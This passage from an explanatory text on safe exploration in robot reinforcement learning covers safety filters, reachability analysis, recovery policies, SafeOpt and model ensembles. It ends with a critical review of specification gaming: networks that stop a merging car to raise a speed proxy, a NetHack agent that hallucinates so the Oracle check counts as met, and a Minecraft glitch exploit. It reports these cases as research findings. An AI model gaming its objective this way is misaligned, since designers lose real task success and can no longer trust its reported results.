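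The calculation is very short for some robots. *CBF-RL* (Yang, Werner and colleagues, 2025) uses a simplified robot whose velocity the policy sets directly. The barrier condition then limits the robot's speed toward an obstacle to α × h, where h is the distance to the obstacle and α is a constant. Suppose α is 1 per second and an obstacle is half a metre straight ahead. If the policy proposes moving forward at 2 m/s and sideways at 1 m/s, the filter cuts the forward speed to 0.5 m/s and leaves the sideways speed unchanged. This takes little enough compute to run in 4,096 simulations at once.

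The guarantee depends on the numbers in the formula. Suppose that a wet floor reduces the maximum braking from 2 to 1.6 m/s². The robot now needs 1.25 metres to stop from 2 m/s. At 1.2 metres it is already too close, although the filter still calculates a margin of 0.2. If the filter waits until the wall is 1 metre away, the robot hits it at

√(2² − 2 × 1.6 × 1) ≈ 0.9 m/s

An error of 20 percent in the braking estimate therefore leaves the robot with 45 percent of its speed at impact. A delay has a similar effect, because at 2 m/s the robot covers 20 centimetres in a tenth of a second. If the designer assumed the lower braking value from the start, the robot would stop 25 centimetres short of the wall on a dry floor, and the filter would block some safe approaches.

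Writing a correct formula is also difficult for a complicated robot. Shinde, Hirsch and colleagues (2026) note in *Safe Stochastic Explorer* that many methods therefore use a simplified model of the robot. For a humanoid climbing stairs, Yang and colleagues defined h as the horizontal distance between the swinging foot and the front of the next step. This helps the robot avoid catching its toe but does not account for balance.

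### Planning for the worst disturbance

Reachability analysis computes the safety margin from the robot's equations of motion, so the designer doesn't have to find a formula. Like a shield, it treats safety as a game, but the opponent is a disturbance such as wind. The computer finds every state from which the robot can stay safe even if the disturbance is always as harmful as possible. If the robot near the wall could brake up to 0.4 m/s² less strongly than expected, the calculation would assume 1.6 m/s², and the robot would start braking at 1.25 metres.

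Fisac and colleagues used this method to protect a physical quadrotor while it learned to control its altitude. It had to stay between the floor and a ceiling of 2.8 metres. The safety calculation allowed for unknown forces that changed the quadrotor's acceleration by up to 1.5 m/s² in either direction. All the weights in the policy started at zero, so the quadrotor's first action was to fall. Near the floor, the filter took over and commanded full thrust. Control passed back and forth between the filter and the policy until, after about 40 seconds, the policy could make the quadrotor climb. The quadrotor never crashed, and after about a minute it was roughly following its target, which alternated between heights of 1.5 metres and 10 centimetres.

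The team then tested what happens when the assumptions are wrong. They switched on a fan near the floor while a lighter quadrotor was flying, which created a disturbance missing from the model. With the filter alone, the quadrotor hit the ground repeatedly. In another flight, a program also compared the measured forces with the range the model allowed. It detected the mismatch, and the safety controller kept the quadrotor away from the moving air. (Other methods use such measurements to learn uncertain dynamics and decide where to explore.)

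The calculation grows very quickly with the number of variables. The quadrotor's safety model had only two, altitude and vertical speed. A grid with 100 values for each has 10,000 points, but a similar grid for the angles and speeds of 12 joints would have 10⁴⁸. Oh and colleagues note that neural networks can now approximate the result for walking robots and racing cars, but the original guarantee no longer holds unless someone can bound the network's errors.

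A different objection from Shinde and colleagues is that most safe-control methods treat safety as avoiding collisions. A robot that tidies a pantry has to touch and push things, so its filter must distinguish harmful contact from useful contact. Whether contact is harmful depends on properties such as an object's weight and stability, which the robot may not know in advance.

### Learning how to get back to safety

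A robot can also learn its filter. *Recovery RL* (2020) uses two policies, one that pursues the task reward and one that guides the robot back to safety when a violation is likely. Before task training begins, the robot learns where violations tend to happen from previously recorded data. On six simulated tasks, the method's trade-off between successes and violations was 2 to 20 times as good as that of earlier methods. It was about three times as good on a physical robot that avoided obstacles using camera images. The method doesn't guarantee safety, and violations have to occur to produce the data it learns from.

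*SafeExplorer* explains that *Leave No Trace*, a 2018 method by Benjamin Eysenbach and others, trains a reset policy alongside the task policy. When the reset policy's value estimates predict that the robot could not return from a state, the robot abandons its attempt and resets. The method is weakest at the start of training, when the reset policy and its predictions are both poor. The Unitree A1 robot that learned two walking gaits without falling avoided this problem because it had a recovery controller from the beginning.

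### What the learning algorithm records after an override

Suppose a policy proposes driving toward a wall at 2 m/s, and the filter reduces the speed to 0.5 m/s. The learning algorithm has to connect the result to one of these two actions, and which one depends on the algorithm, as Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024) explain in *Safety Filtering While Training*. *On-policy* algorithms, such as PPO, learn only from actions the current policy chose, so they must record the proposed 2 m/s with the result of driving at 0.5 m/s. The filter then becomes part of the environment, like a speed limiter in a car. *Off-policy* algorithms can learn from any controller's actions, so they can also record the 0.5 m/s, as if an expert had chosen it.

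If the algorithm records the proposed action, it loses some information. Proposals of 0.6, 1 and 2 m/s all lead to the same movement and the same reward, so the data do not show that 0.6 is nearly acceptable and 2 is far too fast. Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, call this *action aliasing*. The usual remedy is a penalty for the size of the correction:

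reward = task reward − w × (proposed action − safe action)²

With w = 1, the penalties for the three proposals are 0.01, 0.25 and 2.25 points. These penalties push the policy toward the safe speed. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues tried several penalty formulas and got the best results with this one.

Designers can instead build the filter into the policy, so that training adjusts the network through the filter's calculation. This makes aliasing worse. Slightly changing the proposed 2 m/s has no effect on the final 0.5 m/s, so the slope used for training is exactly zero in that direction. Experiments by Markgraf and colleagues confirmed that aliasing does more harm here, but with a suitable penalty, this design performed as well as or better than treating the filter as part of the environment.

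Oh and colleagues proved that the highest return achievable with a perfect filter equals that of the best safe policy, which addresses critics' worry that a filter permanently limits how good a policy can become. A perfect filter passes every safe action unchanged, so every safe policy remains possible. It also replaces every unsafe action with a safe one, so no filtered policy can score higher than the best safe policy. In their tests on Safety-Gymnasium, the filtered policies had no violations during training and ended up performing at least as well as unfiltered ones.

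The theorem requires every episode to begin in a safe state and the same filter to stay on after training. It applies to the final result, not the speed of learning. Fisac and colleagues found that frequent overrides slowed their quadrotor's learning, because the data did not show what would have happened under the policy's own commands. In the drone experiments by Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues, training was faster with a filter, because the policy didn't spend time in crashes and unsafe states. Both effects are plausible, and which one is larger probably depends on how often the filter intervenes.

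### Training on actions from two controllers

A recovery policy often takes over for many steps at a time. The training data then come from two controllers, but an on-policy algorithm requires data from only the policy it is updating. Treating the recovery actions as that policy's own biases every update. The usual correction weights each step by the ratio of the two controllers' probabilities for the action. This does not work when the recovery policy is deterministic, because it then has no probability density to put in the ratio.

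*SafeExplorer* removes this bias by leaving the recovery steps out of one part of the update. The designer marks out a safe region, for example all positions in which the robot is nearly upright. The policy acts inside the region, and the recovery policy acts outside it. The probability of a whole episode is then a product of three factors:

(environment's responses) × (policy's choices inside) × (recovery policy's choices outside)

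Changing the policy's weights affects only the middle factor. The correct direction for the update is therefore the average of

return × (sum of ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ) over the steps inside the region)

where ∇ is the slope with respect to the policy's weights. The recovery steps still matter, since their consequences are part of the return.

When the robot leaves the safe region, the program calculates the value of that state from how the recovery went, instead of relying only on the critic's estimate. It also trains the policy to imitate actions only from successful recoveries. The safe region grows during training, so the policy gradually takes over more of the control.

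The team compared SafeExplorer with ordinary PPO on three simulated robots, with ten training runs for each. They had trained the recovery policies separately, which caused falls too. The last column includes those falls:

| Simulated robot | Falls with PPO | Falls with SafeExplorer | Reduction | Reduction with recovery training included |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 3,899 | 15 | 255 times | 21.3 times |
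| Ant | 37,600 | 866 | 43 times | 2.0 times |
| Go1 | 17,458 | 830 | 21 times | 2.8 times |

SafeExplorer matched or exceeded PPO's final reward on all three. The last column is the fairest for a single project, but if a laboratory reused one recovery policy for many tasks, the reduction would move back toward the larger figure. Methods with a cost budget sometimes did well. On Ant, CPO caused about as few falls as SafeExplorer but earned less than half the reward. On Go1, CPO caused 37,364 falls, more than PPO.

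Correcting the bias was not enough by itself, as HalfCheetah earned less reward with only the corrected update than with any other variant. A version with the biased update earned competitive rewards on two robots but caused 3.4 to 11 times as many falls as the full method. On Ant, selective imitation mattered most. Ant's recovery policy was the least reliable, and no variant without selective imitation reached the team's success threshold in more than 2 of 10 runs.

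A poor recovery policy can be worse than none. On another simulated robot, Walker2D, weak recovery controllers led to about three times as many falls as PPO and prevented the robot from learning its task. The paper recommends measuring how often a recovery policy succeeds before relying on it.

All these results come from simulation, and even the reduced counts would be high for a physical robot. The Go1 trained for 16 million steps. At 100 steps per second that is about 44 hours, with a fall roughly every three minutes.

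### Policies that depend on the filter

A policy trained behind a filter may be unsafe without it. Yang and colleagues measured this with a simulated robot that had to cross a area with obstacles, using 1,000 random layouts:

| Training | Success with the filter on | Success with the filter off |
|---|---|---|
| No safety measures | – | 51.4% |
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Penalty for unsafe proposals only | – | 91.9% |
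| Filter and penalty | 99.0% | 92.7% |

With the filter removed, the policy trained only with the filter on did worse than one trained with no safety measures. This makes sense because a robot that never hits an obstacle during training never receives the penalty for a collision. Alshiekh and colleagues similarly concluded that shields that replace unsafe actions have to stay on after training, because the final policy may still choose unsafe actions whether unsafe proposals are penalized or given the reward of the safe action.

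The penalty largely solves this problem, and it works almost as well without the filter. In this experiment, the filter mainly prevented collisions during training. Training with it also helped somewhat when the team added random disturbances to the robot's motion. Under those disturbances and with the filter off, the policy trained with both the filter and the penalty succeeded 91.7 percent of the time, compared with 87.6 percent for the policy trained with the penalty alone.

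A policy that has never trained with a filter may behave poorly even when the filter is on. It may propose the same unsafe action again and again, and the filter stops it each time, so the robot jerks back and forth at the boundary. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues saw this on a physical Crazyflie, a small quadrotor. Their filter plans a short sequence of actions at every step and checks that it ends in a state where the drone can stay safe. With the filter on, a policy trained without it followed its flight path poorly, while one trained with the filter and a penalty for corrections flew more smoothly and stayed closer to the path.

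Yang and colleagues trained policies for the Unitree G1 humanoid in simulation, with both the filter and the penalty. They then ran the policies on the physical robot without the filter, because noisy estimates of the robot's position make a filter hard to use. The G1 steered around obstacles even when its commands would have led to a collision. It also climbed steps 30 centimetres high, whereas with a policy trained without the barrier terms it caught its feet and stumbled. The team presents these runs as demonstrations and gives no success rates. All the exploration took place in simulation, so the tests show that cautious behaviour can transfer to hardware, but not that the filter would protect a humanoid learning on hardware.

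## Exploring only where the outcome is predicted to be safe

A safety filter relies on what its designer already knows about the robot's motion. Often nobody knows how an untried action will turn out, and the robot can find out only by trying it. It can limit the risk by starting from a controller that already works safely and learning a model that predicts what other controllers would do. The model also estimates how far off each prediction could be, and the robot tries a controller only if even a pessimistic prediction is safe. Each result makes the predictions for similar controllers more certain, so more of them pass this test. The *safe set*, the set of controllers the robot may try, therefore grows outward from the starting controller.

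### A prediction with a margin of error

The usual model for this purpose is a *Gaussian process*, which assumes that similar controller settings get similar scores. For each setting, it gives a mean μ, which is its best estimate of the score, and a standard deviation σ, which measures how uncertain that estimate is.

Suppose that every setting starts with a mean of 0 and a deviation of 1, and that the robot then accurately measures a score of y at one setting. For another setting, whose score has a correlation of ρ with the measured one, the model now gives

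μ = ρ × y

σ = √(1 − ρ²)

Close to the measured setting, ρ is nearly 1, so the prediction is nearly y and the deviation is small. Far away, ρ is nearly 0 and the measurement changes nothing. The designer chooses how ρ falls with distance. One common formula is

ρ = (1 + √3 r) × e^(−√3 r)

where r is the distance between the settings divided by a *length scale*. A short length scale means that the designer expects scores to change quickly from one setting to the next.

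### SafeOpt step by step

Sui, Gotovos and colleagues (2015), in *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes*, built an algorithm called SafeOpt on this model. It needs a threshold h, the lowest acceptable score, and at least one setting that already scores above it. Berkenkamp, Schoellig and Krause (2015), in *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes*, adapted SafeOpt to a robot. In their version, the robot may try a setting x only if

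μ(x) − β × σ(x) ≥ h

The number β sets how cautious the test is. With a threshold of 0.5 and β = 2, the test treats these two settings differently:

| Setting | Mean | Deviation | Pessimistic score | May the robot try it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.6 | Yes |
| B | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.3 | No |

B has the better mean, but under the model it has a 9 percent chance of scoring below 0.5, compared with about 0.1 percent for A. If B resembles A, trying A also provides information about B. Suppose the result leaves B's mean at 0.9 and halves its standard deviation to 0.15. B's pessimistic score then rises to 0.6, and the robot may try it.

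The original SafeOpt uses a limit on how steeply scores can fall between settings. If the pessimistic estimate of a setting's score is 0.8 and scores can drop by at most 2 per unit of distance, every setting within 0.15 units must score at least 0.5. Berkenkamp and his co-authors left this limit out because it is one more number for the designer to tune.

Each round of their version has five steps:

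1. Find all the settings that pass the test. These form the safe set.
2. Mark those that could be the best, meaning that their optimistic score, μ + βσ, is at least as high as the best pessimistic score.
3. Mark those that could enlarge the safe set, meaning that an optimistic result there would let at least one more setting pass.
4. Try the marked setting with the widest gap between its optimistic and pessimistic scores.
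5. Add the result to the model.

The third step has the robot try some mediocre settings at the edge of the safe set. Sui and colleagues tested whether this is worthwhile on 100 random functions, with 100 starting points each. A simpler rule, which always tried the safe setting with the highest optimistic score, also very rarely went below the threshold. But it sometimes got stuck at a local peak because it did not try the edge settings that led to better ones. On average, it ended further from the best reachable score.

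### Tuning a quadrotor in 30 trials

Berkenkamp's team used the method on a Parrot AR.Drone 2.0, a small commercial quadrotor. The algorithm adjusted two numbers that set how strongly the drone reacted to its distance from a target and to its own speed. In each five-second trial, the drone had to move one metre sideways, and its score fell with position errors and control effort. The algorithm chose from a grid of 10,000 combinations, including some that the team knew would crash the drone. The starting combination was stable but performed poorly.

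The threshold had to be lower than the starting controller's score. If the two were equal, the margin for uncertainty would put every neighbouring setting below the threshold, and the safe set could never grow.

No trial scored below the threshold, and the final controller moved the drone quickly and smoothly. The algorithm first tried combinations close to the starting one, then spread out, and finally concentrated on the best region. Ordinary Bayesian optimization, which uses the same kind of model without the safety test, would have begun in the corner of the grid where the model's predictions were least certain, and the controller there is unstable.

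Thirty trials without a failure are limited evidence of safety, since the risk could still be up to about 10 percent per trial. The problem was also very small. *Information-Theoretic Safe Exploration with Gaussian Processes* notes that most methods of this kind need a finite list of settings. With 100 values per parameter, two parameters give 10,000 combinations and twelve give 10²⁴, while a neural network policy has thousands of weights.

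### Returning to safety

SafeOpt assumes that each trial starts afresh, so a setting only has to be safe in itself. A robot exploring a place has to travel from one state to the next, and it may be unable to leave a state that is harmless in itself. For example, the floor of a crater may be flat and firm, but the walls may be too steep for a rover to climb back out.

Shinde and colleagues let the robot enter a state only if the state is safe, the robot can reach it without risking an unsafe state on the way, and the robot can return from it to its initial safe set only through safe states. SafeMDP and GoOSE, two earlier extensions of SafeOpt, handle movement between states but assume that each action has a predictable result. Shinde's team accounts for random outcomes, such as a rover skidding on sand.

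The requirement that a robot can reach a state safely is stricter when its actions have random outcomes. Suppose a rover is heading for a flat ledge, but one time in ten it slides off the path and over a cliff. Even if the ledge is safe and has an easy way back, the rover is not allowed to take that path. After each new measurement, the algorithm adds the states that now look safe in themselves. It then removes those with no sure way back, and finally those the robot cannot safely reach.

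This method requires the robot to know in advance how likely each action is to make it slide. Only the location of the dangers is unknown. In reinforcement learning, the effects of actions are usually unknown too.

### Ensembles of learned models

Learning those effects with a Gaussian process becomes slow as the data grows, because ten times as much data requires about a thousand times as much computation. For complicated robots, researchers often use an *ensemble* instead, a group of neural networks that each learn to predict the robot's next state. Their predictions tend to be similar in situations that resemble the training data and to differ elsewhere, so the spread of the predictions can replace σ.

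Suppose five networks predict that a car will need 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.5 metres to stop, and the wall is 1.4 metres away. The average is 1.1 metres, which would leave room to stop. But one network predicts a crash, and the average plus two standard deviations is about 1.5 metres, so a pessimistic test would reject the action.

Two 2026 studies from ETH Zurich apply this idea to whole policies. Both methods limit the expected total cost of an episode to a budget d, as in a constrained Markov decision process, but they aim to stay within the budget in every training episode.

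### Falling back on a cautious policy

Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, start with a *prior policy*, which is safe but performs poorly. It can come from a simulator or from recorded data. A new policy then learns the task, and before each of its actions the program checks whether

cost so far + predicted further cost + λ × model uncertainty < d

The prediction assumes that the robot takes the proposed action and then follows the prior policy. The last term adds up the uncertainty along the predicted path, and λ sets its weight. If the total reaches the budget, the robot takes the prior policy's action instead.

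Suppose the budget is 10 and the robot has already accumulated a cost of 4. An action with a predicted further cost of 3 and a penalty of 2 for uncertainty brings the total to 9, so the robot takes it. A less familiar action with a predicted further cost of 2 but a penalty of 5 brings the total to 11, which exceeds the budget, so the prior policy takes over. As the robot gathers data, the penalties shrink and the new policy can act more often.

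The new policy trains inside the learned model. A simulated episode ends whenever the check would have handed control to the prior policy, and the final reward is a pessimistic estimate of what the prior policy would have earned from there. Avoiding a takeover therefore increases the new policy's reward only if it can do better than the prior policy. When the team removed these early endings, the policy kept triggering takeovers because its training did not account for them.

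The training reward also includes a bonus for model uncertainty, which encourages the robot to explore unfamiliar situations. The safety check limits this exploration by penalizing uncertainty.

Wendl and colleagues proved that, under their assumptions, the expected cost stays within budget in every episode with high probability. They also proved that the total reward lost by not using the best policy from the start grows more slowly than the number of episodes. If the loss grew with the square root of the number of episodes, for example, the average loss per episode would be half as large over 400 episodes as over 100.

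The team tested the method on a remote-controlled race car that received 60 commands a second and had to reach a goal behind three tyres. The prior policy came from a simulator. Averaged over five training runs, the car finished with about twice the prior policy's reward, and its cost stayed within budget throughout. A second set of five runs, with a prior policy trained on 25,000 recorded steps of real driving, also stayed within budget.

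The method also kept to the budget in five simulated tasks where the physics differed from what the prior policy had trained on, and still did so when the team added random errors of up to 0.25 to commands that ranged from −1 to 1. The measured totals were typically averages over 128 episodes, so single episodes may have exceeded the budget. The theorem likewise covers only the expected total, not every state the robot enters.

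### Staying within budget in every sampled model

Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, replace the uncertainty charge with a set of M complete models of the robot's motion, each of them a plausible version of the truth. Before each episode, the algorithm looks for the policy with the highest return in the average model that also satisfies two conditions:

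expected cost in model m ≤ d − Δ, for every m from 1 to M

expected model uncertainty along the way ≥ a set minimum

The safety margin Δ is included in case none of the models is exactly right. The minimum replaces the exploration bonus, which is hard to tune, and has no effect if the policy with the highest return would already visit enough unfamiliar situations. If no safe policy reaches the minimum, the robot has little left to learn safely, so the algorithm stops exploring and returns the best safe policy.

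For Gaussian processes, the team proved that with high probability every episode's expected cost stays within budget. They also proved that exploration ends after a finite number of episodes with a policy that is nearly optimal among those the robot can safely reach.

The proof requires at least one of the M models to be close to the truth in every state variable, so M may have to be very large. Suppose a random model has a one-in-four chance of being close enough in any single variable. With one variable, 11 models give a 95 percent chance that at least one is close. With seven variables, the chance per model falls to (1/4)⁷, and the same 95 percent chance takes about 49,000 models.

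Vignola and colleagues used far fewer samples. In simulations of a pendulum and of a pole on a moving cart, 30 were enough to keep the robot within its budget in all five training runs while reaching nearly the best possible return. When the team applied the limit only to the average model, the robot exceeded it in both tasks. The simulations used a faster sampling method that the proof does not cover.

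The hardware test used the same kind of race car. Because of delays in the controls and cameras, the model needed several past measurements, 45 numbers in all, which is too many for a Gaussian process to handle easily. The team therefore used an ensemble of five neural networks. They first trained it on 25,000 real steps from a safe but poor policy, then let the car learn for 75 episodes in each of three runs. Its reward rose above that of the initial policy, and its cost stayed within budget. A version that limited only the average prediction had higher costs during training.

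Safety was measured by the kinetic energy the car lost in collisions, and the limit of 15 allowed light contact with the tyres, so a "safe" run could include collisions. The team states that the Gaussian process theorems do not apply to the ensemble version, so the hardware result supports the general idea of testing a policy against several models, but not the proof. The two studies share several authors and the same test setup, so neither independently confirms the other.

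### What the guarantees take for granted

All of these methods must be given a safe starting point. For the quadrotor, it was a stable controller. For the race car, it was either a good enough simulator or thousands of steps of careful driving without the new method's protection. Vignola and colleagues note that without any prior knowledge, the problem has no solution, because there would be no basis for judging the first action safe.

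The methods also assume that outcomes change smoothly, and the size of each step depends directly on this assumption. Suppose that the threshold is 0, β is 2 and the robot has measured a score of 2 at one setting. By the formulas for a single measurement, another setting passes if

2ρ − 2√(1 − ρ²) ≥ 0

which requires ρ to be at least 0.71. With the correlation formula given earlier, that means a distance of at most 0.62 length scales. If the length scale is 0.05, as it was for the quadrotor, the robot may move up to 0.031 from the measured setting. If the designer had assumed 0.1, it could move up to 0.062 on the basis of the same single measurement. A controller that suddenly becomes unstable between those two distances would pass the test. Berkenkamp and colleagues recommend a short length scale when in doubt, at the price of more trials.

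The uncertainty estimates must be honest as well, and the theory demands more caution than robots use in practice. In the proof by Sui and colleagues, the multiplier on the standard deviation is

√(2B + 300 × γ × ln³(t/δ))

Here B limits how irregular the function can be, γ measures how much t trials could reveal about it, and δ is the permitted probability of failure. (This γ has nothing to do with discounting.) With B and γ both equal to 1, 30 trials and a δ of 5 percent, the multiplier is about 280. No robot could explore with such a margin. Vignola and colleagues rely on a later and much tighter bound, which for a single quantity is

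B + √(2 × (γ + 1 + ln(1/δ)))

With the same values it gives about 4.2, still about twice the 2 that Berkenkamp's team used. At β = 2, a setting that only just passes has a 2.3 percent chance of being unsafe. If all 30 trials were independent and this borderline, the chance of at least one being unsafe would be about 50 percent. The real figure was probably lower, because many of the trials were not borderline. But the theorem does not explain the clean record on the quadrotor, which was partly due to the problem being well behaved.

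With ensembles, there is no formula to check. The networks all learn from the same data, so they can agree and still be wrong. For example, five networks trained only on the recording of steady walking without falls might all predict that a leaning robot will stay upright, and there would then be little spread between their predictions to indicate danger.

### Safe options that the robot cannot reach

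Even when every assumption holds, the robot may never find the best safe option. Suppose that gentle controllers score 0.8, somewhat stronger ones score 0.3 and the strongest score 1.2, and that a score below 0.5 is unsafe. The strongest controllers are safe, but a robot that starts with a gentle one could learn this only from trials in or beyond the unsafe region. Sui and colleagues therefore promise only the best score that the robot can safely reach from its starting point.

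Vignola and colleagues point out that the set of safe policies can also consist of separate regions, and that their guarantee covers only the region connected to the starting policies. If a safe policy in another region is available, a designer can add it as a starting point. A smaller safety margin can also connect regions that a larger one separates, but it requires more accurate models.

### When conditions change

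These methods also assume that the robot and its surroundings stay the same. The original SafeOpt never removes a setting from its safe set, which is reasonable if the true scores are fixed. But the ant robot's feet wore through within hours of walking, and a gait that was safe on new feet may not be safe on worn ones. Berkenkamp's version recalculates the safe set in every round, so the set can shrink. However, it weights old and new measurements equally, so it reacts slowly to changes.

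In *Who Improves the Robot?*, Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2026) discuss robots that repeatedly update their own software. An update can undermine the evidence for safety just as wear can, because it changes which states the robot visits and how it estimates danger. They argue that the robot's operators or software must check the cost estimates, uncertainty bounds and return paths against current conditions before the robot explores further. The safe set may have to shrink, and if no available trial is still safe on the evidence, physical exploration must pause.

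The argument for pausing follows directly from pessimistic prediction, because a robot that continued would be exploring without the protection that justified its earlier trials. The paper includes no experiment on pausing, and its review of the field finds little evidence about safety across repeated updates.

Risk also adds up over those updates, as it does over single actions. If the probability of a violation in round k is at most δₖ, the probability of at least one violation over all rounds is at most

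δ₁ + δ₂ + δ₃ + …

A designer could keep this sum below 5 percent by setting the limit at 2.5 percent in the first round and halving it in each later round. But each smaller limit requires a wider safety margin, so fewer trials pass the test and pauses become more likely.

Pausing also requires a state in which the robot can safely wait. A robot arm can usually stop where it is, but a quadrotor in the air has to land first, and a humanoid halfway through a step has to regain its balance. The usual fallback is the starting controller, which may no longer be safe if a motor has weakened or the floor is wet. The robot also collects no data while paused, so the safe set cannot grow again until someone repairs the robot, measures the new conditions or supplies another safe controller.

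## What the cases show about goal pursuit by machines with bodies

Most of the failures described so far happened in simulation, and the damage that teams recorded on physical robots was minor. Some researchers nevertheless see these failures as a warning about more capable machines. Dharna and colleagues make much of this argument, which has four premises:

1. Designers specify objectives imperfectly.
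2. Stronger optimization finds more of the gaps between the stated objective and what the designer wants.
3. A machine that acts in the physical world has more ways to exploit those gaps than a program in a closed simulation.
4. Some physical harm cannot be undone.

The conclusion that more capable robots trained by trial and error will eventually do serious harm does not follow from the premises alone. People might notice and repair every fault while it is still harmless, so the argument also requires the assumption that some faults will go unrepaired until they cause serious damage.

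### Imperfect objectives and collections of anecdotes

There is strong evidence that designers specify objectives imperfectly. Almost every proxy reward is hackable in the formal sense, and competent teams have written rewards that a robot could earn by flipping a brick or dropping a plate. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) notes that learning the reward from people avoids the most obvious mistakes but can still lead to reward hacking, even in simple environments.

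It is much less clear how often a flawed objective leads to gaming. The best-known evidence comes from two collections of anecdotes. For the first, Lehman and colleagues asked researchers in simulated evolution for surprising stories. They received 90 submissions and published 32 anecdotes, which they call a "greatest hits" collection. Only two of its four categories concern flawed fitness functions and exploited bugs. The others cover valid but unexpected solutions and parallels with biology. The second, by Dharna's team, added 26 anecdotes in August 2026, 16 of them new first-hand accounts.

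Neither collection shows how often gaming occurs, because nobody counted the projects in which nothing odd happened. A hundred cases could have come from 1,000 projects or from 100,000. The collections also aren't independent, since Joel Lehman and Jeff Clune worked on both. The evidence Dharna and colleagues present doesn't establish their conclusion that mischief is the rule for AI agents and not the exception.

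The anecdotes show that gaming is possible with many kinds of objectives and algorithms. To find out how gaming changes with capability, researchers have to vary capability and measure the result.

### Stronger optimization

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, ran the first systematic test of this kind. They wrote nine flawed rewards for four simulated settings and trained neural networks of different sizes on them, with the largest between 100 and 10,000 times the size of the smallest. They then scored each policy on the true reward:

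| Setting | Flawed rewards | Cases where the true reward fell |
|---|---|---|
| Road traffic | 4 | 3 |
| Epidemic policy | 2 | 1 |
| The Atari game Riverraid | 2 | 0 |
| Insulin doses for a diabetic patient | 1 | 1 |

In one traffic task, a policy controlled a car that had to merge onto a highway. The true reward depended on the average journey time, and the proxy used average speed instead. Some invented numbers show why this matters. Suppose that 20 cars are driving at 30 m/s and one is waiting to join. If it merges and everyone slows to 25 m/s, the average speed is 25 m/s. If it stops on the ramp, the average is

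(20 × 30 + 0) / 21 ≈ 28.6 m/s

Small networks learned to merge, and larger ones learned to stop the car. Stopping earns more proxy reward, but the people in the car never arrive.

In four of the five cases where the true reward fell, it fell abruptly once the network passed a certain size, so a designer who had tested only smaller networks would have had little warning. A high correlation between the proxy and true rewards did not prevent gaming, since the two were positively correlated in most of the tasks where gaming occurred.

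Two of the other four flawed rewards were in versions of Riverraid. In one version, the proxy rewarded a plane for surviving while shooting as little as possible, and the true reward was the game score. Larger networks flew better, survived longer and passed more checkpoints, so they also scored more points. Some policies exploited a bug that stopped the plane at the start of the level. In the other version, the proxy gave too little weight to smooth movement. Larger networks did not lower the true reward there, but longer training eventually did.

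These results are now of mostly historical interest. Pan and colleagues used small networks, and none of their settings involved a robot arm or a walking robot. They also deliberately chose flawed rewards, so five out of nine is not an estimate of how often ordinary designers have problems.

Dharna and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment in which a program playing the dungeon game NetHack had to find a character called the Oracle, several levels down. It succeeded 40 percent of the time, far more often than earlier programs, without leaving the first level. The program killed and ate a yellow mold, which causes hallucinations, and waited until a nearby monster took on the Oracle's appearance. The environment counted this as success, a loophole that earlier, weaker programs had never found.

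In a 2022 Minecraft experiment, more relevant skill had the opposite effect. A glitch let the program make an item appear in its inventory without crafting it, and the reward function counted the item as real. A model trained broadly on videos of human play learned to use the glitch and got stuck, because it could not use the fake items to make anything else. A version trained on the first few minutes of human games, when players reliably craft basic tools, did not get stuck this way.

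More optimization brings a policy closer to whatever behaviour earns the most reward. That behaviour was a proper stack under the brick-stacking reward but riding in circles under the first bicycle reward. More optimization therefore leads to gaming when the highest-scoring behaviour is a gamed one. This has happened in robot studies, where stronger optimization against a faulty judge sometimes reduced real success at opening drawers, and choosing among more candidate actions widened the gap between a faulty verifier's scores and the outcomes.

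### Three ways around a limit on the body

Three cases from Lehman and colleagues show that even a simple machine can have many physical ways to reach a goal. In each, the robot lacked an ability that seemed essential, and a search algorithm found a way to get the result without it.

Ecarlat and colleagues used MAP-Elites, an evolutionary algorithm that collects many different solutions instead of a single best one, to find controllers for a robot arm that moved a small box on a table to as many different places as possible. They then disabled the gripper so that it could no longer open or close by itself, and expected the arm to do little more than push the box around. Some controllers instead pushed the box toward the arm's base, moved the gripper close to the box and swept across the table so fast that the box forced the fingers apart and ended up between them. The arm could then carry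 the box to a wide range of places. The objective depended on where the box went and included nothing about how the gripper should work.

In 1996, David Moriarty and Risto Miikkulainen evolved neural networks that moved a simulated arm called OSCAR-6 to a target point in the air. After they modified the simulator, evolution took five times as long. The change had accidentally switched off the arm's main motor, so the arm could not turn directly toward distant targets. The networks still reached them by moving the elbow slowly away from the target and then whipping it back. Inertia turned the whole robot a little each time, and the networks repeated the motion until the arm arrived.

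Friction probably explains why the two elbow movements did not cancel out. Suppose the unpowered joint turns only when the torque on it exceeds 2 newton-metres. A slow elbow movement that produces 1 newton-metre would not turn the base, but a fast one that produces 4 would. The networks were selected for reaching the target, and that objective did not require them to use the main motor.

The last case involves a robot with six legs. Cully, Clune and colleagues (2014), in *Robots that can adapt like animals*, used MAP-Elites to build a large store of gaits in simulation. They described each gait by the share of time that each foot touched the ground, in steps of 25 percent. With five possible values for each of six feet, there are

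5⁶ = 15,625

combinations, and the algorithm looked for the fastest gait in each. It filled about 13,000 of them. The team had assumed that one combination was impossible, the one in which all six feet touch the ground 0 percent of the time. But the simulated robot flipped onto its back and walked on its elbows with its feet in the air. The measurement ignored the first few tenths of a second, which gave the robot time to turn over.

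Lehman and colleagues classify the elbow gait as a valid solution rather than cheating. The algorithm found a fast gait without foot contact, as the task required.

### Persistence without intention

None of the three cases requires intention to explain it, although the machines can look determined. Each algorithm produced many variations, scored them and kept the best ones. The algorithm had no information about which movements the researchers expected, so using an elbow was as good as using a foot if the robot moved forward. The apparent persistence comes from the number of attempts. A finished controller might be so inflexible that it would fail if someone moved the box a few centimetres.

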